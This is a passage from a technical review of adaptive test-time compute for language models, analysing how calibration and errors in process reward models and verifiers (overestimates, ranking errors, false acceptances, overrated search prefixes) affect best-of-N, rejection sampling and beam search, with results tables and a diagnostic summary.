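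| Method | Accuracy, InternVL2.5-8B PRM | Tokens (millions) | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-VL-7B PRM | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PRM, best-of-16 | 33.3% | 23.3 | 35.2% | 23.3 |
| Standard PRM, adaptive, score only | 34.5% | 13.8 | 35.2% | 11.9 |
| Standard PRM, adaptive, substitute uncertainty | 35.5% | 19.1 | 36.9% | 17.7 |
| BetaPRM, best-of-16 | 36.4% | 23.3 | 37.6% | 23.3 |
| BetaPRM, adaptive | 37.6% | 15.8 | 38.8% | 16.0 |

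Li and colleagues conclude that setting the budget by score alone saves computation but clearly lowers accuracy. That is true relative to BetaPRM, which was 3.1 and 3.6 points more accurate. But BetaPRM is also better, by about the same margin, at choosing among a fixed 16 solutions, so better selection could explain most of the difference. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by always selecting solutions with the original PRM.

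Compared with the standard PRM's own best-of-16, which is the fairer baseline, the score-only version lost no accuracy on average and used 40% to 49% fewer tokens. Uncorrected scores were thus good enough for deciding when to stop once the system had several solutions to compare. They failed in Park and colleagues' test, where the rule set the number of samples from the question alone.

### Predicting the whole distribution

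In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) kept Park and colleagues' framework but replaced quantile regression. They point out that a model which learns each quantile separately can give inconsistent values, such as a 60% quantile that is lower than its 50% quantile. It also gives only the quantiles chosen before training.

Ma and colleagues instead use conditional optimal transport. Optimal transport converts one distribution into another while moving the values as little as possible. For single numbers, this means matching them in order, lowest to lowest and highest to highest. Ma and colleagues trained a network to do this for success rates, using the PRM's internal activations for each prefix. The resulting curve gives every quantile and never decreases.

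They then use the whole curve to set the budget. For each possible N, they average the chance of at least one success over the predicted success probabilities, and choose the smallest N whose average reaches the target. In the earlier example, where a fifth of similar-looking problems have a success probability of 0.05 and the rest have 0.6, a 90% target would require 14 samples. Using only the average success probability would give four samples, and using the 10% quantile would give 45. With 14 samples, the group would reach the target overall, but each of the harder problems would have only a 51% chance of at least one success.

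With the Qwen PRM, optimal transport cut ECE by an average of 70% on MATH problems and 52% on AIME, compared with 47% and 25% for quantile regression. Both comparisons somewhat favor optimal transport because the quantile regression was simpler than Park and colleagues' own version, with a single layer on top of an unchanged PRM. The MATH figures also include the problems used for training. Even after the correction, ECE on AIME ranged from 0.09 to 0.42.

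The method failed with Math-Shepherd's PRM, whose average ECE on AIME rose by 48%. For solutions by R1-Llama-8B, it rose from 0.22 to 0.54. Quantile regression did slightly worse. Ma and colleagues say the correction depends on how well the original PRM ranks solutions and is sensitive to differences between the training and test problems.

The allocation experiment measured accuracy and average budget as the target rose from 50% to 99.9%. With raw scores, the budget hardly changed. A question that scores 0.99, for example, needs only two samples even at the highest target. With corrected scores, the average budget varied widely, and accuracy rose with it. On MATH-500, the strongest solvers came close to their best accuracy with six samples, about a tenth of the maximum.

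A fixed budget would also produce a rising curve as N increased if the PRM chose well. Ma and colleagues do not plot this curve, so their results do not show whether allocating samples by the corrected scores works better than splitting them equally. In their main comparison of allocation methods, optimal transport was more accurate than quantile regression at the same quantile, and quantile regression deteriorated sharply on AIME above the 80% quantile. But the two methods can give different estimates at the same quantile, and a higher estimate means fewer samples, so some of the accuracy difference may reflect a difference in budget.

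### The cost of labels and the move to new solvers

All these corrections need measured success rates, which take a lot of computation to obtain. Park and colleagues note that solutions typically have 20 or more steps. At 20 steps, measuring success rates for 500 problems, with eight solutions each and eight continuations per prefix, takes 640,000 continuations for one solver. If the average continuation is half as long as a full solution, that is equivalent to generating 320,000 solutions. The correction saved Qwen-2.5-7B 49 samples per problem on MATH-500, so it would take about 6,500 problems to save as much computation as the labels required. This assumes that the alternative is to draw 64 samples every time; compared with a fixed budget of 15, the correction would save nothing.

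Best-of-N sets the budget from the question alone, so it could use pass rates as labels instead of success rates for every prefix. Measuring 500 pass rates with 64 attempts each takes 32,000 solutions, a tenth of the computation above, and produces far less noisy labels. Damani and colleagues take this approach with predictors that estimate success from the question. Beam search needs labels for prefixes, as does any method that makes decisions partway through a solution.

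The other two papers needed less new labeling. Ma and colleagues trained on Park and colleagues' continuations, and Li and colleagues used an existing dataset with 16 continuations per prefix. But a correction is trained on one solver's success rates, so it may overestimate a weaker solver's chance of success, as Park and colleagues say of PRMs on their project page. None of the three papers tests a correction trained on one solver with a different solver.

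The evidence on new problems covers only mathematics, not code or science questions. A team that replaced its solver would probably have to collect the labels again.

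## How errors in the score become wasted or insufficient search

Whether a correction is worth the cost of its labels depends on how much damage the uncorrected errors do. Suppose a solver has a 10% chance of solving one problem at each attempt and a 60% chance of solving another, and the verifier gets the two scores the wrong way round. With a 99% target, Park and colleagues' formula sets these budgets:

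| True success probability | Score | Attempts needed | Attempts given | Chance of at least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 44 | 6 | 47% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 44 | Almost 100% |

Both scores are off by 0.5. The overestimate more than halves the harder problem's chance of success, while the underestimate wastes 38 attempts on raising the easier problem's chance from 99.6% to almost 100%.

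The total is 50 attempts, the same as with correct scores, so the mistake can't be detected from the amount of computation. But the expected number of problems solved falls from 1.99 to 1.47. This is worse than ignoring the scores and splitting the 50 attempts equally, which would solve an expected 1.93 problems.

If the system can check each answer with certainty and stop at the first correct one, the underestimate does almost no harm, because the easier problem uses 1.7 attempts on average, however many it is allowed. The overestimate still limits the harder problem to six attempts. Park and colleagues mostly found overestimates, and with raw scores their rule drew about one sample per question.

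### Errors in ranking

A system that divides a fixed budget among problems needs to rank them by how likely another attempt is to succeed, but its estimates can be too high or too low overall. Bae measured how quickly the benefit of this ranking disappears as the ranking gets worse. In his simulations, a perfect verifier checks each attempt, and a problem leaves the pool once it is solved. The baseline gives the unsolved problems equal turns. The main alternative, Thompson Sampling, keeps a distribution of plausible pass rates for each problem, draws one value from each, and attempts the problem with the highest draw. Each distribution starts from a difficulty signal and shifts downward whenever an attempt at that problem fails.

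Bae used a related model's pass rates on the same problems as the difficulty signal and added increasing amounts of random noise to them. The table shows the change in the share of MATH problems solved, in percentage points, compared with giving every problem the same number of attempts. The budget averaged 16 attempts per problem.

| Rank correlation, Pythia-1.4B | Gain | Rank correlation, Gemma-2B | Gain |
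|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | +12.2 | 0.74 | +3.8 |
| 0.83 | +8.5 | 0.66 | +2.2 |
| 0.67 | +4.2 | 0.53 | +1.0 |
| 0.50 | +1.9 | 0.40 | +0.3 |
| 0.42 | +0.6 | 0.32 | −0.8 |
| 0.29 | −0.8 | 0.24 | −0.6 |
| 0.19 | −1.1 | 0.15 | −0.8 |

With the best signal, Pythia-1.4B solved nearly twice as many problems as with equal turns. As the signal gets worse, the gain falls faster than the correlation, and at a correlation of 0.67 about two-thirds of the gain is gone. Thompson Sampling breaks even with equal turns at a correlation between 0.3 and 0.4. A greedier rule, which always attempts the problem with the highest estimated chance of success, needed about 0.55 to break even on Gemma-2B. Below the break-even point, using the signal solves fewer problems than equal turns because it withholds attempts from problems the solver could have solved.

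Bae also tried signals that take fewer resources to obtain. The solvers were weak for their benchmarks, with average pass rates below 10%, except in the test with a dissimilar model.

| Signal | Rank correlation with pass rate | Gain over equal turns (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on the words of the problem | 0.05 to 0.23 | 0 or less |
| Features from small language models | 0.10 to 0.46 | −2.1 to −0.1 |
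| Difficulty judgments by Gemini and Claude | 0.36 to 0.40 (Pythia), 0.58 (Gemma-2B) | −0.1 to +1.7 |
| Past results of a dissimilar model | 0.42 | −1.1 |
| Past results of a related model | 0.69 to 0.93 | +3.4 to +13.7 |

Gemini's and Claude's ratings of problem difficulty agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The ratings also matched Llama-3-70B's pass rates fairly well (0.77 to 0.81), but the match got steadily worse for weaker solvers, down to 0.36 to 0.40 for the Pythia models. Showing the rater 20 examples of what Pythia-1.4B could and couldn't solve barely helped. A strong model can judge which problems are hard for strong models, but that isn't much use for predicting where a weak model fails. A PRM built on a strong model may have the same weakness when it scores a question before any solution steps exist.

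Bae didn't test PRM scores as a signal, and the PRM studies described earlier don't give a rank correlation with pass rate. The closest figure is Iyengar's correlation of 0.59 between a software issue's average verifier score and how often the solver fixed it. That would be enough to break even in these simulations. But the average came from 22 attempts per issue, and a system that has already made 22 attempts has little compute left to allocate.

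Past results exist only for problems that some model has already tried. They suit benchmarks and training sets, which developers run repeatedly, but they aren't available for a user's new question.

A high correlation also does not guarantee a gain. Bae generated new samples on 200 of the harder MATH-500 problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the solver and the 7-billion-parameter version's results as the signal. The correlation was 0.77, yet at 16 attempts per problem Thompson Sampling solved 4.2 points fewer than equal turns. Equal turns already solved 91%, so almost all the remaining gain had to come from a few hard problems, and the signal directed attempts away from them.

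Mixing each problem's distribution with the one for all problems partly remedies this by reducing reliance on the signal. When Bae chose the mixture by cross-validation, the losses on this solver shrank to between 0 and 0.5 points, but the gain for a weaker solver also fell, from 2.9 points to 1.6 at four attempts per problem.

### Errors in acceptance

A system that stops when the verifier accepts an answer depends on both the ranking and the verifier's verdicts. Bae repeated the simulation with verifiers that made mistakes at a fixed rate. The table shows the gain over equal turns at 16 attempts per problem, using the related model's results without added noise.

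| Benchmark and solver | No errors | 1% false acceptances | 2% false acceptances | 5% false acceptances | 20% false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | +11.1 | +10.1 | +6.7 | +0.6 | +12.1 |
| MATH, Pythia-6.9B | +11.7 | +8.8 | +7.3 | +0.3 | +11.6 |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | +3.4 | +3.4 | +1.9 | 0.0 | +4.7 |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-8B | +3.3 | +2.7 | +1.9 | +0.3 | +3.1 |

This happens because a problem leaves the pool whenever the verifier accepts an answer, right or wrong. If the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers, a problem that the solver can never solve leaves after 20 attempts on average, and over half of such problems leave within 16. A policy that gives every problem equal turns therefore stops attempting unsolvable problems even without a difficulty signal. Every policy empties the pool before the budget runs out, so the order of the problems no longer matters.

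The damage goes beyond the lost gain, because many of the accepted answers are wrong. For a problem with a 1% pass rate, the acceptance rate is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 6%, and only about a sixth of the accepted answers are correct. The system would stop early on such a problem and report success.

Bae also calculates the false acceptance rate, α, that a workload can tolerate. A problem with acceptance rate a takes an average of 1/a attempts to leave the pool, so a hopeless problem takes 1/α. The gain is zero once the budget covers these attempts for every problem. For Pythia-1.4B with 16 attempts per problem, this happens when α is 5.5%, and for Gemma-2B when it is about 3.8%.

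Much of the gain is lost before then. For Pythia-1.4B, half the attainable gain is lost when the false acceptance rate α reaches about 0.25 divided by the number of attempts per problem, which is about 6% with four attempts, 1.6% with 16 and 0.4% with 64. A verifier that is accurate enough for a small budget may therefore accept far too many wrong answers when the budget is large.

False rejections do much less harm in this simulation. If the verifier rejects a fifth of correct answers, the chance that an attempt produces an accepted correct answer falls by a fifth on every problem. The problems stay in the same order of difficulty, and each needs 25% more attempts on average. But Zhou and colleagues found that real verifiers tend to reject more correct answers on harder problems, which would increase the number of attempts needed by a larger proportion on those problems.

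Rejections also lower the success rate when there is no second attempt. Iyengar examined a software agent that fixed 32.5% of issues in one try. When a verifier discarded every fix that scored below 0.5, the rate fell to 25.1%, because some of the discarded fixes were correct. With two attempts, the best threshold was lenient, and a stricter one helped only with four or more.

Both kinds of error are harder to remove than these simulations suggest, because a verifier tends to repeat its mistakes. In Iyengar's data, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of using one raised the acceptance of correct answers by 2.4 points and of wrong answers by 2.7. The share of problems solved changed by at most 0.3 points.

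Bae then replaced the simulated verifier with the real reward models described earlier. The test used the same hard MATH-500 problems, with an average of two attempts each. The first two result columns are for equal turns.

| Verifier | Problems solved | Wrong answers accepted (share of problems) | Gain from a related model's results (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 25.6% | 0% | +2.5 |
| Qwen PRM, accepting 1% of wrong answers | 3.5% | 1.5% | +1.1 |
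| Qwen PRM, accepting 5% of wrong answers | 12.6% | 7.2% | +1.7 |
| InternLM2 Reward 7B, accepting 5% of wrong answers | 2.1% | 8.2% | +0.9 |

The strict threshold rejected most correct answers, which hurt performance far more than better allocation could help. Replacing a perfect verifier with the Qwen PRM at 1% lost 22 points, while a good difficulty signal gained one or two. With the learned verifiers, no policy solved more than about 1% of hard GPQA questions, so allocation could make almost no difference there. For problems like these, a better verifier would help more than a better budget rule.

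### Errors inside a search

Beam search can't recover a good prefix once it has dropped it. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) models a PRM's score as the prefix's true value plus a fixed bias and random noise. Picking the highest score therefore favors both high true value and noise that raises the score. As the number of candidates grows, the highest noise value among them tends to increase.

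Suppose one candidate can still lead to the right answer and the rest are dead ends, and its true value is higher than theirs by one standard deviation of the noise in the verifier's scores. With the same verifier, that candidate gets the highest score 76% of the time against one dead end, 55% against three and 26% against 15.

Joo and Klabjan prove a lower bound on the chance that the search picks a dead end. The bound rises with the noise and the number of dead ends, and falls as the number of viable candidates grows. They conclude that a wider search may not help, since it adds both dead ends and viable candidates. But if one candidate in four is viable, going from 4 candidates to 16 in the example raises the chance of picking a viable one from 55% to 67%. Widening the search is risky mainly when viable steps are rare, which is when a rule that gives harder problems more computation would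 widen it most.

Small risks also build up with depth. A search that has a 5% chance of losing its last viable prefix at each step still has one after 20 steps only 36% of the time. Keeping k prefixes at each step helps, because the search then fails only if at least k dead ends outscore every viable candidate.

Joo and Klabjan used a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM to guide two small solvers on four mathematics benchmarks with two budgets. Step-by-step search was less accurate than best-of-N in nine of the 16 comparisons, more accurate in five and equally accurate in two. They then modified the search to keep prefixes that score well but differ from one another, in case the PRM overrates a whole group of similar ones. This raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 0.6 to 4.4 points. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the PRM's scores on 100 problems, ordinary search lost 12.7% of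 its accuracy and the modified search lost 1.4%. The size of the difference is uncertain because the paper gives the noise-free accuracy of ordinary search as 76% in one place and 71% in another.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, show the effect of search size more directly. They compared beam search with sampling the same number of independent solutions, and measured coverage, which doesn't depend on how the final answer is chosen. The table shows their results for DeepSeekMath 7B with a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data. A positive figure means that beam search had higher coverage.

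| MATH level | Difference in coverage, 1 solution | Difference in coverage, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8.5% | −11.6% |
| 2 | +18.9% | −24.4% |
| 3 | +12.1% | −42.5% |
| 4 | +13.5% | −43.8% |
| 5 | +2.5% | −37.8% |

The PRM helps at every difficulty level with one solution but hurts at every level with 32, most of all on the harder problems. The comparison even gives search an advantage, because search generated eight candidate steps for each solution it kept.

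To find the cause, Yu and colleagues continued the candidates at each step of failed searches to see which could still reach the right answer. This test used a verifier trained on final outcomes instead of the PRM. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and benchmark, the search had viable candidates at some step but dropped them all. These verifiers and solvers are old and small by current standards, so the crossover would probably come later with better ones, though the mechanism would be the same.

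A search may also look successful after this mistake. The remaining dead ends were kept because they scored highly, so a rule that treats high scores as a sign of an easy problem will then narrow the search.

### Long solutions and rare steps

Accepting candidates at random in proportion to their scores, as LATTS can, avoids always choosing the one with the luckiest score, but it lets small errors accumulate in another way. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A solver writes strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and any string without a *c* is right. With a perfect verifier, the solver would choose *a* and *b* equally often. If the verifier overrates every prefix ending in *a* by 10%, the solver chooses *a* 52.4% of the time. This bias hardly matters over 20 steps, but over 10,000 steps it produces about 5,240 *a*'s, where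 an unbiased process would produce 5,000, give or take 50.

Their second example is a verifier whose score arrives one step late. The score shows whether the previous step was bad but can't help choose the current one, so it is useful only to a search that can go back. Rohatgi and colleagues propose an algorithm that steps backward at random, with probabilities set by the scores, and prove that it prevents errors from growing with length for a broad class of verifiers. This fits the LATTS experiment in which going back a step worked better than starting again.

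Even without noise, a verifier's training target can push a search away from hard steps. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) models reasoning as a path through a tree, where the solver takes easy steps often and hard steps rarely. The verifier scores a path by how often it gives the right answer across all problems of a type. In one example, the shortcut of comparing two decimals digit by digit answers some questions, but deciding whether 0.8 + 3.1 is greater than 2.11 + 1.0 requires doing the sums. If the shortcut works for most questions of this type, it gets the higher score, even on questions where it fails.

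More search then makes failure more likely. If the solver writes the easy step 10% of the time, 29 candidates have a 95% chance of including it. Once it appears, the verifier scores it above the hard step, and the search drops the hard step, which is the only one that leads to the answer.

In a toy simulation with 15 candidates per step, search reduced hard paths from 27% of the solver's valid paths to less than 1%. Applying best-of-N to whole paths, with the same number of candidates, left the mix almost unchanged. The result depends on the assumption that the verifier scores a method by its general record, whereas a real PRM takes the question as input and can detect that a shortcut doesn't apply. Bu and colleagues warn against applying the theory directly to large models, but it suggests checking how a PRM scores correct but unusual steps.

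### Why small budgets don't predict large ones

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a team generally can't catch these problems by testing a verifier with a few samples per question and extending the trend. The analysis uses the verifier's ROC curve for a single question, which plots T, the share of correct answers that pass, against F, the share of wrong answers that pass, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient.

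They study best-of-N and rejection sampling, in which the solver writes answers until one scores above a threshold. For rejection sampling, accuracy is pT/a and the average number of samples is 1/a, where p is the pass rate and a = pT + (1 − p)F is the acceptance rate. A stricter threshold means more samples. As it tightens, both T and F usually shrink toward zero, and what matters is the ratio between them. If that ratio approaches s, the slope of the curve at its strict end, accuracy approaches

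sp / (sp + 1 − p).

Best-of-N approaches the same limit. Its accuracy for any N of at least 2 is

1 − (1 − p)N ∫ [(1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))]^(N−1) dF,

with F running from 0 to 1. The bracket is the chance that a random answer scores below the threshold at that point on the curve. The whole term after the minus sign is therefore the chance that a wrong answer beats the other N − 1.

To see how two verifiers can match at first and then separate, suppose each gives only high or low scores, with ties broken at random. The first gives a high score to 67.5% of correct answers and 7.5% of wrong ones. The second does so for 60.75% and 0.75%. Both have an AUROC of 0.8. For a problem with a 10% pass rate, best-of-N gives these accuracies:

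| N | First verifier | Second verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 4 | 24% | 25% |
| 16 | 45% | 62% |
| 64 | 50% | 89% |

With two samples, accuracy depends only on the pass rate and the AUROC, so the verifiers tie exactly. With 64, the selected answer nearly always has a high score, and the second verifier does better because it gives so few wrong answers high scores. A small test contains hardly any of these high-scoring wrong answers, so it can't measure how common they are. Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-N results up to any chosen N are compatible with accuracy approaching either 0% or 100% as N grows. If the ROC curve is concave, more samples can't lower accuracy, but small tests still can't establish a useful upper limit on it.

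Their experiments show the same thing on a smaller scale. With Qwen3-1.7B as the solver on GSM8K, verifiers with 4 and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy at small budgets and clearly different accuracies at larger ones. Iyengar reaches a related result for a system that picks at random among accepted answers. With N samples, false acceptances can lower its accuracy by at most N times their average rate. At a 1% rate, four samples lose at most four percentage points, so the verifier looks nearly perfect when N is small.

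The limit also falls as problems get harder. For the second verifier, with s = 81, it is 99% at a pass rate of 50%, 90% at 10% and 45% at 1%. A rule that gives 64 samples to the hardest problems therefore uses the verifier where its limit is lowest, and a trial with four samples is little help in predicting how well that will work. There is even more reason to stop early if a wrong answer is worse than no answer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* found that the best number of attempts was often below ten in that case.

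Like LATTS, rejection sampling needs no advance estimate of difficulty. If the verifier's ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples, though any advantage disappears at large budgets.

### Testing before allocating

Small tests can measure the verifier's errors directly if the answers have known labels. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) estimates the gain from rejection sampling using a single round of verdicts. Across 144 pairs of solvers and verifiers, the estimate correlated with the actual gain, and the correlation was stronger when the limit was ten attempts than when it was three. This result doesn't contradict Dorner and colleagues, because the estimate relies on error rates measured at a fixed decision rule, not on a trend in accuracy.

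Iyengar's planner applies the same idea to the whole budget. It estimates the pass rates and the verifier's errors from a labeled pilot, usually with 8 to 64 samples per task, then chooses the models, the number of samples and how strictly to verify. In each setting, some version of the planner came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short of it in at least one setting. Because the planner chooses one plan for all the tasks at a given budget, these results show the value of knowing the verifier's errors more than that of scoring each problem's difficulty.

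Each type of error calls for its own test, and all of these tests need problems with known answers.

| Error | Effect on computation | Effect on accuracy | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score too high | Too few attempts | Large loss on hard problems | Compare scores with measured pass rates, separately for hard problems |
| Score too low | Too many attempts | Little, unless other problems need the budget | Look for large budgets on problems that the solver nearly always gets right |
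| Problems in the wrong order | Attempts go to the wrong problems | Can be worse than an equal split | Measure the rank correlation with pass rates, then compare with equal turns |
| False acceptance | Sampling stops too soon | Wrong answers, and a limit that more samples can't raise | Measure the rate on hard problems and multiply it by the planned number of attempts |
| False rejection | More attempts for each accepted answer | Small with many attempts, large with one or two | Count rejected correct answers at each level of difficulty |
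| Overrated dead ends in a search | The search extends prefixes that can't succeed | Loss grows with width and depth | Compare coverage with the same number of independent solutions |
| Preference for common steps | The search repeats familiar methods | Loss on problems that need a rare step | Continue the dropped prefixes and count how many reach the right answer |
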